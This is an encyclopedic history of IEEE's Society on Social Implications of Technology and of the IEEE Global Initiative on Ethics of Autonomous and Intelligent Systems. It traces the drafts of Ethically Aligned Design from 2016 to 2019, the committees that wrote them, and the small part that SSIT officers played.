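# The IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology and the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems

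## The society, the standards body and the launch of the Initiative in 2016

The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems is a program on the ethics of AI that the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) launched in April 2016. Its main publication, *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), appeared as a draft in December 2016, a second draft in December 2017 and a First Edition in March 2019. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, also has a membership society, the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), which has studied how technology affects people since the early 1970s. SSIT and the Initiative belong to different branches of IEEE, a distinction that is essential to understanding what SSIT contributed. The two are easy to confuse because, by the end of 2016, SSIT's president and one of its vice presidents sat on the Initiative's Executive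 Committee.

### Two branches of IEEE

IEEE is a professional association with over 420,000 members, according to the First Edition of its *Ethically Aligned Design*. Members group themselves by region and by field of interest. The groups by field are the technical societies: the Computer Society, the Robotics and Automation Society, SSIT and several dozen more.

IEEE's societies sit below six bodies that its bylaws call major boards (IEEE, 2022). Two of these are relevant here, the Technical Activities Board and IEEE SA. The president of every society has a seat on the Technical Activities Board, which, according to IEEE, has 63 voting members and covers 46 societies and technical councils. IEEE SA has its own Board of Governors, with at most 14 voting members. Members of the Standards Association elect its president and four of the governors, and the bylaws reserve no seat on that board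 for any society.

Each board reports to IEEE's Board of Directors, and neither reports to the other. The directors have given the IEEE Standards Association authority over all of IEEE's standardization work, though a society can still sponsor and oversee a standards project, as SSIT later did. Under the bylaws, the major boards are also to coordinate programs that bear closely on one another's missions, but coordinating a program does not make it jointly owned. An IEEE SA program does not become an SSIT program because SSIT's president joins one of its committees, or a Robotics and Automation Society program because a past president of that society chairs it.

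### SSIT before 2016

SSIT began with a petition. Pessah's *From the editor* (1972), in the first issue of the group's newsletter, reported over 400 signatures from IEEE members. Five years later, Kaufman's *A brief sketch of CSIT's history* (1977) gave the number as more than 600 and dated the petition to February 1972. The petitioners wanted a professional group that would make IEEE members sensitive to the effects of their technology on society and find ways to predict those effects.

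Sources differ on the founding year too. In IEEE SSIT's *50 years of good trouble*, Clinton Andrews, SSIT's president at its fiftieth anniversary, dated the start to a vote of the Technical Activities Board on 24 June 1972. The society's records page, IEEE SSIT's *SSIT records archive*, gives 1971. The evidence for 1972 is better, since the vote has an exact date and Cunningham (2017), then SSIT's president, also counted from that year in *SSIT's 45th Anniversary*. The 1971 date may come from a petition. Bogumil (1981), in *Social implications of technology*, mentioned a membership petition of 1980 and a similar one nine years earlier, which would mean that the organisers were already collecting signatures in 1971.

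The board created the Committee on Social Implications of Technology. The committee's first newsletter, in December 1972, listed five purposes under the title *IEEE Committee on Social Implications of Technology* (1972). They included support for social responsibility in engineering practice and programs for "predicting and evaluating the impact of technology on society". Pessah promised readers discussion of electronic warfare, pollution, urban crime, electronic surveillance, and data banks in government and private hands.

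The committee took nearly ten years to become a society. IEEE's Executive Committee (not the Initiative's later committee of the same name) gave conditional approval on 12 January 1981. *News, notes, and comments* (1981) lists the conditions: a satisfactory constitution within six months, a check that the new society would not encroach on other parts of IEEE, and the addition of the history of electrotechnology's social aspects to its field of interest. Final approval followed on 6 June 1981, as Bogumil reported, though the society dates its existence from 1982. The newsletter ended after 36 issues, according to *The committee on social implications of technology of the IEEE TAB* (Bogumil, 1981). *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* replaced it in March 1982.

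By 2016 SSIT was giving the Barus Award to whistleblowers. Stephan's *Notes for a History of the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology* (2006) describes the society's members as coming from many engineering specialisms and from professions outside engineering. Its flagship conference is the annual International Symposium on Technology and Society. The IEEE SSIT's *SSIT Brochure 2025* (2025) also lists a symposium on ethics in engineering, which met in Vancouver in May 2016, and a series on Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who wrote about automation and its social effects in the mid-twentieth century.

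The Wiener conference series, which met in Boston in 2014 and Melbourne in 2016, is SSIT's clearest link to autonomous systems before the Initiative. Greg Adamson, who started the series and was SSIT's president in 2015 and 2016, saw Wiener's work as a forerunner of current debates on ethics in the design of such systems, according to his biography in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), the first draft of EAD. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, a prominent robot ethicist and author of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, was one of SSIT's Distinguished Lecturers and had served on its Board of Governors. However, Arkin's books came from commercial and university presses, and a conference series on Wiener is quite different from a set of principles for AI. By 2016 SSIT had long asked the relevant questions and had people who had worked on them, but this history includes no SSIT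 text on autonomous systems that the Initiative could simply have adopted.

### The launch

John C. Havens, who later became the Initiative's executive director, published "Creating a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence" on the news site Mashable on 3 October 2015. The 2016 draft cites the article in its end notes. The article shows that Havens was working on the idea six months before the launch, but not that IEEE was. When the Board of Governors of IEEE SA praised the First Edition, it spoke of consensus achieved in "less than three years", which fits a start in the spring of 2016.

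The IEEE Standards Association announced the program as "The Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems". It invited any individual or representative of an organisation with a serious interest in the subject to join, and it expected members from law, economics, philosophy, politics and health as well as engineering. An Executive Committee would give strategic guidance, while separate committees would draft proposals for standards and language for codes of conduct. Participants would first meet in person that August at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in The Hague. The announcement names no technical society as a partner.

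The Initiative's name changed twice. By December 2016 it included "Artificial Intelligence", and a year later the program was called the Initiative "on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems". The second change matched IEEE's preference for the term "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) over "AI", which it considered vague.

Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist and co-chair of the committee on general principles, described the first months of the work in a blog post, *Ethically Aligned Design* (Winfield, 2016). He recalled a demanding timetable and meetings held mostly by telephone. He urged readers to join a committee, or to suggest a new one if they saw a gap. He doubted that the group would have gone from nothing to a first publication within the year without Havens's energy.

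In IEEE Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of IEEE SA, gave two reasons for launching the Initiative. He wanted to get past both fear of autonomous technologies and uncritical admiration of them, and to show that aligning technology with ethical values would help innovation and reduce the fear. He thought that engineers who build first and consider harm afterwards may take humanity "to places where nobody wants to go". IEEE had had a professional code of ethics for decades, which told members how to behave, but Karachalios thought designers also needed methods for finding out, before a system is built, what its users and others with a stake in it value.

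The Initiative's 2016 mission statement was to ensure that "every technologist is educated, trained, and empowered to prioritize ethical considerations" in design and development. IEEE defined "technologist" to include anyone who researches, designs, manufactures or publicises autonomous and intelligent systems, as well as universities and companies. By December 2017 it had replaced "every technologist" with "every stakeholder", making the breadth of the original definition explicit. It had also added that the technologies should advance "for the benefit of humanity".

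### Guidance without the force of a standard

IEEE SA ran the Initiative under its Industry Connections program, a framework for groups that want to work on an idea before any formal standard exists. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE SA Industry Connections Committee Operations Manual* (2023) sets out the rules. IEEE SA approved the version used here in April 2025, so details may have differed in 2016. A group submits a proposal, the Industry Connections Committee reviews it and makes a recommendation, and a governance board within IEEE SA decides. The process does not require a technical society to take part. Activities may precede or supplement standards, "but they do not themselves develop IEEE standards". Rudi Schubert, who directs the program, says in the IEEE Standards Association's *Industry Connections spotlight* that participants "can do anything except standards".

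EAD carries the IEEE name on its cover, but it is neither a technical standard nor the official position of the institute. In the First Edition, IEEE describes the Initiative as a program of IEEE SA with the status of an "Operating Unit" of IEEE. It attributes the opinions in the text to the authors and says they do not necessarily reflect the policy of IEEE or of the authors' employers, and may not reflect the views of every listed contributor. An SSIT officer's name in the acknowledgements is therefore not proof that the officer, or the society, agreed with a given recommendation. The endorsement EAD received in 2019 came from the Board of Governors of IEEE SA, which offered the work to governments, businesses and the public "for consideration and guidance".

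The 2016 announcement referred to standards, certifications and codes of conduct, but the Initiative settled on two main products. The first was EAD, a body of guidance under a Creative Commons licence that let any organisation adopt parts of it for non-commercial use. The second was a stream of proposals for standards. Members could recommend a project based on their committee's work, and if IEEE SA approved it, a separate working group wrote the standard through the formal process. By December 2016 IEEE had approved three such projects, the first of the P7000 series.

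The Initiative could therefore start a standard but not write one. The formal process also gave the societies a way to take part that Industry Connections did not, since each P7000 project listed in the First Edition has a society supporting it.

### The people in charge

Raja Chatila, a roboticist, chaired the Initiative's Executive Committee. In 2016 he was a director of research at the French National Center of Scientific Research (CNRS) and head of a robotics institute at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris. His research covers robot navigation, motion planning, learning and human-robot interaction. He had been president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society in 2014 and 2015, and he belonged to a French commission on the ethics of research in digital science. The First Edition also lists him as co-chair, with Corinne Cath, of the committee on methods for ethical research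 and design.

Havens came from outside engineering. He had been an executive at a large public relations firm, a vice president of a technology start-up, a consultant to consumer brands and, for fifteen years, a professional actor. He wrote two books on technology and well-being, *Hacking Happiness* and *Heartificial Intelligence*, and founded a non-profit on the same theme. He ran the Initiative as its executive director, and by 2019 he also co-chaired a committee on personal data with Katryna Dow and one on well-being with Laura Musikanski.

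The biographies of Chatila and Havens in the 2016 draft do not mention a post in SSIT. This is some evidence that neither held office in the society that year, because the same pages list the SSIT posts of Adamson, Arkin and Philip Hall, then a vice president of the society, as well as Chatila's past presidency of another IEEE society. The biographies do not show whether either man was an ordinary member of SSIT.

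The First Edition singles out Eileen Lach, IEEE's former General Counsel and Chief Compliance Officer, for her part in the Initiative's origin inside IEEE. IEEE thanked her for a conviction that "served as a strong catalyst" for the Initiative's development. She sat on the Executive Committee and led the editing committee with Karen Bartleson. IEEE also thanked Karachalios for "leadership and constant support". He was an engineer with a doctorate in nuclear reactor safety who had worked on public policy at the European Patent Office, and as managing director he headed the staff of the body that ran the program. Acknowledgements are a courtesy and weak historical evidence, and these do not date Lach's intervention or describe what she did. Still, IEEE chose to credit its chief lawyer and the head of its standards arm, and SSIT does not appear in the work for which it credited them.

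### TechEthics, the parallel program

A second IEEE ethics program started at about the same time, and SSIT's president, Adamson, did hold a formal position in it. The April 2016 announcement placed the Initiative within a wider IEEE effort that included a new "Ethics, Society & Technology Program" for public debate. By December IEEE was calling the wider effort IEEE TechEthics. Adamson chaired the committee that oversaw TechEthics, the Technical Activities Board's Ethics, Society and Technology Committee. The committee and the April program share a name, which suggests that the program became TechEthics.

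IEEE changed its account of how the two programs were related. In the 2016 draft, it described the Initiative as contributing to a broader effort "known as the IEEE TechEthics™ program". In the First Edition, it presented the Initiative and TechEthics as two contributions to a larger conversation about ethics in technology. Neither version puts the Initiative under Adamson's committee. As the committee's chair, he had authority over TechEthics, but in the Initiative he held a seat on the Executive Committee, alongside other members with no connection to SSIT.

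## The 2016 draft and the SSIT officers on its committees

IEEE published Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016, eight months after the launch. It was a draft for public discussion. About a fifth of its 136 pages list the members of the Executive Committee and sixteen other committees. Four of those members are listed with a past or present post in SSIT. Only one of them, Ronald Arkin, belonged to a committee that wrote a section of the draft.

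### How the committees made the draft

Eight committees each discussed one topic and wrote one section. According to IEEE, more than one hundred people contributed, from every continent but one. Most came from North America and Europe, which IEEE acknowledged as a weakness. Winfield guessed that 40% were women, and noted that the contributors included diplomats and officials as well as engineers, lawyers and philosophers.

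After months of telephone meetings, the committees met in The Hague at the end of August. IEEE thanked some 90 people for improving the text at its "SEAS Europe Event", which is almost certainly the same meeting. A drafting committee of seven then revised the drafts with the committee chairs. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister and the vice-chair of the Executive Committee, led the drafting committee. None of the seven members' entries mentions SSIT. Lach, as General Counsel, reviewed the whole document.

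IEEE called the proposals "candidate recommendations" so that nobody would take them as final. It warned that a committee's members might not have reached consensus on their section. It asked for public comments by 6 March 2017 and planned to consider them at a meeting in Austin, Texas, that June.

### The eight sections

The sections are divided into "issues". Each issue presents a problem as a question or a short claim, with background and candidate recommendations. The summary at the front lists 59 issues. Version 1 abbreviated "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems" as AI/AS, while later editions use A/IS.

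| Section | Chairs in December 2016 | Issues | One of the issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Alan Winfield | 4 | How to make AI/AS accountable |
| Embedding values | AJung Moon, Francesca Rossi | 7 | Systems face many norms, which may conflict |
| Methods for research and design | Raja Chatila, Corinne Cath, Sarah Spiekermann | 12 | Degree programs leave out ethics |
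| Safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Malo Bourgon, Richard Mallah | 4 | Adding safety to a more capable system later may be difficult |
| Personal data | Michelle Finneran Dennedy, John C. Havens | 8 | Whether a person could have an "algorithmic guardian" |
| Autonomous weapons | Richard Mallah | 11 | Such weapons lend themselves to covert use |
| Economics and humanitarian issues | Raj Madhavan | 9 | Retraining cannot keep pace with technological change |
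| Law | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Derek Jinks | 4 | How to guarantee legal accountability for harm |

The first principle, on human benefit, illustrates how the committees argued. The general principles committee posed the issue as "How can we ensure that AI/AS do not infringe human rights?" and set out three demands in the background section. Designers and operators should respect human rights, freedoms, dignity and cultural diversity. Systems must be "verifiably safe and secure" for as long as they operate. If a system causes harm, it must always be possible to find the root cause.

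The committee made two candidate recommendations. The first is for governance frameworks, "including standards and regulatory bodies", to oversee how systems are assured and how accidents are investigated, and so help build public trust. The second is for a method for translating existing and forthcoming legal obligations into "informed policy and technical considerations". The committee did not say who should set up the regulators or what powers they should have.

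In its main recommendation, the weapons committee asked technical organisations to accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society, that audit trails help to ensure such control, that the makers of these technologies should understand the implications of their work, and that professional codes should cover work intended to cause harm. It also raised the issue that codes of conduct often set standards for engineers' behaviour but not for the things they build. This is close to SSIT's founding concern with social responsibility in engineering. Yet none of the committee's nine members is listed with an SSIT post, and Arkin, who had written a book on lethal robots, was not a member, for reasons not given in the lists.

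Arkin instead sat on the economics committee, which also had nine members. The issues it raised ranged from misleading media coverage of AI to the worry that any AI policy may slow innovation. The committee also thought the Initiative needed more active members from developing nations.

### Where the SSIT officers sat

| Person | SSIT post | Seats in the Initiative | Among those thanked for attending the 2016 meeting |
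|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Adamson | President, 2015–16 | Executive Committee | No |
| Philip Hall | Vice president | Executive Committee; policy committee | No |
| Ronald Arkin | Former member of the Board of Governors; Distinguished Lecturer | Executive Committee; economics committee; affective computing committee (co-chair) | Yes |
| Jim Isaak | Vice president in 2015 | Ecosystem mapping committee | No |

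Three of the fifteen members of the Executive Committee therefore had a tie to SSIT, a high proportion for one small society. But members also had ties to other IEEE societies. Chatila, Madhavan and Arkin had all held posts in the Robotics and Automation Society, and Arkin had helped found its committee on robot ethics. Stephen Diamond was a former president of the Computer Society, and Yu Yuan was standards chair of the Consumer Electronics Society. IEEE headed only Adamson's biography with an SSIT title. It headed Hall's with his place on the Government Relations Council of IEEE-USA, the institute's organization for its American members, and Arkin's with his post at Georgia Tech.

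Adamson is listed only on the Executive Committee, as are Diamond and Yuan. No section of Version 1 therefore came from a committee that included SSIT's president. Any influence he had on the text would have come through the Executive Committee's strategic guidance or through comments not recorded in the lists.

Hall's second seat was on the policy committee, one of four new committees preparing material for the Austin meeting. In Version 1, the committee supplied a two-page description with two issues and no candidate recommendations. The issues were how to help governments, non-profits and other public service bodies adopt AI more quickly, and how to help the public and private sectors explore new uses of AI together "without excessive limitations". IEEE again listed Hall by his IEEE-USA role. He chaired IEEE-USA's committee on transport and aerospace policy and co-chaired its new committee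 on AI policy, so he probably got this seat more through that work than through SSIT. He also belonged to the working group for P7000, the first standards project that the Initiative inspired.

Arkin was the most active of the four. Besides his work on economics, he co-chaired the new committee on affective computing, the study of machines that sense, model or display emotion. His co-chair, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, was also on the economics committee. The affective computing committee had 17 members, including Rosalind Picard and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab, but its chapter first appeared in the next draft. In an October article for the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, Arkin named the Initiative among the bodies working on the ethics of intelligent machines. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *What Should We Learn From... Ethics and Autonomous Systems*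 (2016) features the article.

Isaak was one of five people on the ecosystem mapping committee, which surveyed the AI field for the rest of the Initiative. His entry lists the SSIT vice presidency third, after his presidency of the Computer Society and his time as an IEEE director. It is the only entry in the sixteen committee lists that mentions SSIT.

No chair of any of the eight sections is listed with an SSIT office, but the lists are a poor guide to ordinary membership, which IEEE did not record. They can also omit offices. The committee entries for Hall and Arkin leave out their SSIT posts, which appear in their Executive Committee biographies, and most of the other contributors had no biography in the draft. Some of the hundred or so contributors may well have belonged to SSIT or spoken at its conferences.

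The December 2016 masthead of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), SSIT's quarterly, lists the society's officers, its elected board members and the magazine's editors. Apart from Adamson and Hall, none of them appears in the committee lists of Version 1. This partial check makes it unlikely that a larger group of SSIT leaders then in office served on the committees under other titles.

### IEEE's thanks to SSIT

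In Version 1, IEEE thanked SSIT as one of twelve organisations that had made "seminal efforts regarding AI/AS Ethics". The others included the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the robotics society's committee on robot ethics, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI. "Seminal" was a generous word, since OpenAI was then a year old and the Partnership on AI, also on the list, was less than three months old.

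In the thanks, IEEE recognised SSIT as a body, which it did not do in the committee lists, but it did not say that SSIT had helped with the draft. It listed SSIT alongside organisations outside IEEE, as another organisation in the field. Being on the list does not rule out a part in the drafting, since the list also includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Bourgon was an executive, and AI-Austin, which Firth-Butterfield ran. In a separate passage, IEEE thanked organisations for recent research and named particular reports, but did not mention SSIT.

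Version 1's end notes also show little sign of SSIT's published work, though end notes record only part of what a committee has read. They cite law, philosophy, computer science and a good deal of work on superintelligence, but no article from *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* and none of Arkin's books. In September 2016 the magazine had published an article by Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga on the need for a common language for regulating autonomous weapons. Confusion over definitions was one of the issues the weapons committee addressed.

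### What SSIT published about the Initiative

SSIT's own publications contained very little about the Initiative in 2016. The most telling example is a president's column by Adamson, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Is Ethics an Emerging Property?* (2017). The magazine posted it online on 29 June 2017, but the column dates from 2016. It appears in the contents of the September 2016 issue, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Technology, Culture, and Ethics* (2016), and Adamson refers in it to a July 2016 conference as past and an August 2017 meeting as upcoming.

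Adamson wrote that, after more than four decades of "an often lonely journey" for SSIT, others across IEEE were now seeking its expertise in ethics. For example, IEEE's Future Directions Committee was inviting SSIT to join each of its new initiatives, such as those on the Internet of Things, the brain and big data. The Technical Activities Board had set up its Ethics, Society and Technology initiative, in which SSIT was playing "an important part". SSIT would also help with an ethics discussion at a congress of IEEE's regional sections in Sydney. Adamson did not mention the Global Initiative.

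The omission matters because the column listed SSIT's work on ethics and called for volunteers, so an SSIT role in the Initiative would have belonged there. Adamson knew IEEE's ethics programs well, since he chaired the committee that oversaw TechEthics, the program he wrote about. Most likely, he saw TechEthics as work in which SSIT took part and the Initiative as something else. He may also have left the Initiative out because the column is short, or because he had not yet joined the Executive Committee, as the membership lists date only from December.

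He did not mention the Initiative in his other two columns between the launch and Version 1 either. Adamson (2016), in *Do We Just "Build Stuff"?*, asked whether technologists have a responsibility to the communities their inventions disrupt. He had been a typographer until desktop publishing wiped out most of the trade, and he recalled that Norbert Wiener had warned a leader of the typographers' union that this would happen.

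The last column came out on 12 December, the day before Version 1, and dealt with AI directly. In *Listening To Our Technologies*, Adamson (2016), a member of the Executive Committee, argued that if a breakthrough in AI comes, its makers will have only a hint of how it works, so it would be dishonest to tell the public that it is "safe". They should instead describe the precautions they are taking and argue that these are effective, and if they cannot, "then we probably shouldn't be trusted at all". This is hard to reconcile with the general principles committee's demand for systems that are "verifiably safe and secure". Adamson was writing about a future breakthrough and the committee about every kind of system, but his view implies that some systems could not be verified in that sense. He did not refer to the draft, but his argument raises a substantive point about its first principle.

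SSIT was also holding its own discussions of AI ethics, including a keynote panel it initiated at the July 2016 Wiener conference in Melbourne on whether "we" can program ethics into AI. The speakers came from IBM, the London School of Economics and elsewhere. According to Adamson, they fully agreed on almost nothing except that the question was too simple. The Initiative's committee lists do not include any of the five panellists he named or the chair, the magazine's editor Katina Michael.

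In 2016 the IEEE SSIT blog ran posts by Isaak on voice assistants, big data and killing with robots, but no headline from that year refers to the Initiative or to EAD. The Robotics and Automation Society advertised a webinar on Version 1 for 11 January 2017, and IEEE billed Chatila as a guest. Five days later, with the call for comments still open, the January newsletter from IEEE SSIT (2017) reported board elections and membership growth but did not mention the draft.

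Adamson finally named the Initiative in the February newsletter from IEEE SSIT (2017), as an example of the more than two dozen IEEE activities he counted with a significant ethics component. He named the IEEE Ethics conference as an activity that SSIT itself supported. He did not mention that he and Hall sat on the Initiative's Executive Committee, or that readers had three weeks left to comment on its draft.

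The same newsletter does contain the first signs of joint work. SSIT and the IEEE Standards Association were among the financial sponsors of the next Ethics conference, which Hall would chair that November on the theme of "Ethical Innovations in AI/AS". SSIT's magazine was also planning a joint special issue with the robotics society's magazine, with Havens and Michael as two of the four guest editors on the robotics side. By the autumn the Initiative had helped draw SSIT into standards work. Hailey and Bennett (2017), in *IEEE-SSIT Tackles Standards Development*, called the Initiative a "major catalyst" for the society's decision to become a standards sponsor. Adamson led that effort with his successor, Paul Cunningham.

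## The 2017 draft and the 2019 First Edition

The Initiative's committees rewrote *Ethically Aligned Design* twice after December 2016, for Version 2 and the First Edition. By 2019 the text had grown from 136 pages to almost 300, and the committees no longer called their recommendations "candidates". Arkin and Hall, who both had ties to SSIT, had been founding co-chairs of committees that wrote new chapters, but neither was still on the Executive Committee.

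### Two rounds of comments

Readers sent more than 200 pages of comments on Version 1, according to IEEE's *Executive Summary* for Version 2. Sara Mattingly-Jordan, a member of the Initiative, wrote a report on the insights those comments had prompted. The committees kept the eight original topics and added five: classical ethics, well-being, affective computing, policy, and mixed reality, which blends digital and physical surroundings. The number of issues rose from 59 to more than 120.

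| | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2016 | December 2017 | March 2019 |
| Sections by topic | 8 | 13 | 10, plus an opening chapter |
| General principles | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| People involved | More than 100 | More than 250 | More than 1,000 |
| Status of the proposals | Candidate recommendations | Candidate recommendations | Recommendations |

The last headcount comes from the IEEE SA Board of Governors, and it probably includes everyone active in the Initiative, not only those who wrote or edited text.

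Version 2 drew over 300 pages of comments. IEEE posted them, changing only the font and spacing, while the committees reviewed them for the next edition. Anyone can therefore compare what commenters asked for with what the committees later wrote. Page counts are evidence of interest but a poor measure of how much the comments changed the text.

### From candidate recommendations to recommendations

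In Version 2, IEEE said it planned to finish the work by forming a new organising committee, with members from every committee and every P7000 working group, to set criteria for a vote on each candidate recommendation. The vote would follow IEEE SA's consensus protocols. IEEE also thought it "very likely" that the final version would be arranged by theme or principle and no longer by committee.

The second part of the plan did not happen, since IEEE still arranged the First Edition's chapters by committee. It is less clear what became of the vote, because IEEE's account mentions "a vetting process" within the community that produced the text, but no ballot. Reviewers checked whether the chapters were consistent, mature enough, and in line with IEEE's existing policy statements. They also considered IEEE's need to stay neutral, and so credible, in areas where it might later become active.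 After this review, IEEE felt able to speak of recommendations "without any further restriction".

A candidate recommendation was an option that a committee was still debating, while a recommendation had passed the review. The change raised the proposals' standing within the Initiative but did not give them more force outside it. IEEE kept its disclaimer that the opinions were those of the authors.

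The IEEE SA Board of Governors endorsed the First Edition before the text was final. In its resolution, which IEEE prints at the end of the volume, the board described the edition as still "in the process of final editing and publishing". The board thanked the Initiative's leaders and members, commended the way they had worked, and endorsed the result as guidance. This is hard to read as approval of each recommendation, because the wording could still change and much of the praise was for the process. SSIT had no part in the decision as a society, because it has no reserved seat on the board.

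### The chapters IEEE left out

The First Edition omits three of the thirteen topics in Version 2: autonomous weapons, extended reality (the new name for mixed reality), and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. IEEE said it could not include them "for timing reasons", and that the chapters might appear in a later edition or another IEEE publication once they had passed review and IEEE had accepted them.

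IEEE's explanation is plausible but gives little detail. The chapters had not finished their review, which covered maturity, consistency with IEEE policy and neutrality as well as editing. A chapter on weapons could easily have taken longer on any of these grounds. In Version 2, IEEE had grouped the three topics it later left out with affective computing, under the heading "Future Technology Concerns". All the omissions therefore came from the more speculative or contentious part of the draft. This is equally consistent with the chapters being immature and with IEEE being cautious, and the explanation does not settle which it was.

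The First Edition omitted substantial material from the 2017 draft. In the 2017 summary, the weapons committee's points included meaningful human control, audit trails, and trained, clearly identifiable operators. The safety committee warned that unintended behaviour may become more dangerous and harder to correct as systems approach general intelligence, and that some designs probably cannot be aligned with human interests. The First Edition still includes a general demand, in the summary of its law chapter, that governments and industry identify decisions that nobody should delegate to a machine.

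### Three pillars and eight principles

IEEE added an opening chapter to connect the principles with the rest of the book. The chapter bases the whole work on three "pillars". The first, universal human values, means that A/IS should respect human rights, increase well-being and serve everyone, not one company or nation. The second, political self-determination and data agency, is the idea that these systems can support democracy if people control the data that make up their identity. The third, technical dependability, covers whether a system does its job reliably and safely, and whether others can check that it does.

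The eight general principles are more specific. Three of them were not among the five in Version 2.

| Principle | Demand in the First Edition | In Version 2? | One recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights | Yes | Find a way to turn legal duties into technical considerations |
| Well-being | Treat increased human well-being as a primary measure of success | Yes | Use the best widely accepted well-being metrics |
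| Data agency | Let people access and securely share their data | No | Test software agents that authorise each use of a person's data |
| Effectiveness | Give evidence that a system works and suits its purpose | No | Make test results available to users and regulators |
| Transparency | Make the basis of any decision discoverable | Yes | Write standards with testable levels of transparency |
| Accountability | Provide an unambiguous rationale for decisions | Yes | Keep registers showing who is legally responsible |
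| Awareness of misuse | Guard against all potential misuses and risks | Yes | Educate the public, lawmakers and police |
| Competence | Specify, and follow, the skill that safe operation requires | No | Build in safeguards against incompetent operators |

IEEE links data agency, transparency and accountability to all three pillars, human rights and well-being to two, and the remaining principles to one each.

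Some of the demands go further than the committee's explanations support. The transparency principle requires that the basis of a decision "always be discoverable". Yet the committee conceded that some systems "may defy simple explanation" and, in its discussion of competence, that machine learning might leave no clear record of how a system reached its current state. It responded by proposing different levels of transparency for different audiences. The user of a care robot might get a button that makes the robot explain what it just did, while an accident investigator would get something like a flight recorder. These aids are useful, but neither guarantees that a true explanation exists.

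IEEE also claimed that the drafts had been influential, noting that the European Commission's expert group on AI had named EAD as a major inspiration for its draft ethics guidelines.

### How the human rights principle changed

The committee on general principles reworked its first principle in each version. In 2016 it asked how to ensure that systems do not infringe human rights. In 2017 it changed the question to an instruction to ensure that they do not. In the 2019 version, the principle was that A/IS "shall be created and operated to respect, promote, and protect" those rights. Promoting and protecting rights takes positive work, while a designer can avoid infringing them by leaving things out. Engineering standards use "shall" for requirements, although EAD is not binding.

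The recommendations changed as well. The 2016 draft had two, and the First Edition has four:

- Governance frameworks, "including standards and regulatory bodies", remain. In 2016 they were to oversee how people assure systems and investigate accidents. In 2019 they are to ensure that the use of A/IS does not infringe rights, freedoms, dignity or privacy, and that its effects are traceable.
- The call for a way to translate legal obligations into policy and technical terms also remains. The committee added that the method should allow for different cultural norms and legal systems.
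- People should always keep the final say over what A/IS do.
- Nobody should grant A/IS a status on a par with human rights, at least for now.

The committee still did not say who should create the regulators. The principle concerned universal rights, but the committee now also asked for a method that respects diverse cultural norms, without saying which should take priority when the two conflict. It did acknowledge that coding human rights directly into a system "may be difficult or impossible", and proposed that engineers adapt the United Nations' guidance for businesses and include human rights in their risk assessments.

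In the 2019 text, IEEE dropped the committee's 2016 requirement that systems be "verifiably safe and secure" throughout their working lives, and said instead that society must assure their safety and security. A new principle of effectiveness partly replaces the requirement. Under it, creators should define measures of whether a system stays within its "risk tolerances" and publish guidance on interpreting the results. This is closer to the view in Adamson's December 2016 column that developers should describe their precautions and not promise safety. He was on the Executive Committee throughout and could have made the point there, but nothing in the First Edition connects the revision to him. The public comments, which ran to over 200 pages, could equally have prompted it.

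The committee's further reading for this principle includes Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. SSIT's conference series honours Wiener, but the book is too well known for the citation to be a sign of SSIT's influence.

### The affective computing chapter

The work of Arkin's committee is the best evidence that someone with a tie to SSIT affected the text. In Version 2, the committee started from the view, stated in IEEE's *Affective Computing*, that emotion is integral to human reasoning and that people are therefore open to emotional influence, whether good or bad. Machines that sense or display emotion could thus do harm by amplifying or dampening what people feel.

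The largest change between 2017 and 2019 concerned sex robots. In Version 2, the committee devoted an issue to whether governments should ban them. It weighed possible benefits, such as less human trafficking, against the risks of objectifying women and disrupting relationships, and recommended "regulation, not a ban". It would also have allowed supervised therapeutic use if studies showed that this reduced reoffending by sex offenders. The First Edition dropped the issue. An endnote places therapeutic and personal uses of intimate robots outside the book's scope and refers readers to an article by John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University who by then co-chaired the committee with Joanna Bryson. The committee renamed the section "When Systems Care" and focused on robots that look after children, adults and the elderly.

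The First Edition kept several safeguards from the 2017 draft. Intimate systems must not reinforce gender or racial inequality, and caring systems should not isolate their users from other people. A system may manipulate a user psychologically only if the user knows about it and consents.

The committee treated nudging, the subtle steering of behaviour, in a similar way. It wanted users to opt in, to be able to recognise a nudge and check the facts behind it, and to find out afterwards "how, why, and by whom" they had been nudged. It also wanted extra protection for children and others who cannot give informed consent. In 2017 the committee suggested that nudging might be appropriate where benefits to the "global community" outweigh those to the individual. It removed this suggestion from the 2019 text but left open whether a government may use a robot to encourage charitable acts.

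The revision made the guidance on deception stricter in some ways and looser in others. IEEE's 2017 chapter set three conditions: the deception must benefit the person deceived, an outside authority must approve the designer's reasons, and the user must have opted in, knowing the contexts in which the system may deceive. The 2019 chapter words the first condition more tentatively (such deception "may be" acceptable) and suggests a licensing body or regulator as the authority, but it omits the opt-in condition. In the chapter's background section, the committee asked whether the lack of consent should restrict deceptive systems, but did not answer. Without the opt-in, a person in a care home would depend on a regulator's judgment that a robot's deception was for their own good.

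The committee also recommended that companies keep human employees at every level of decision-making, that customers be able to reach a person, and that sellers not market A/IS as persons. It supported the last recommendation by arguing that there is "no coherent sense" in which A/IS could suffer emotional loss, since engineers could avoid or remove any such feeling. In 2017 it had made the broader claim that AI could not be made to suffer at all. Even the narrower claim is weak, because being able to leave a feeling out does not show that a system built with it would feel nothing.

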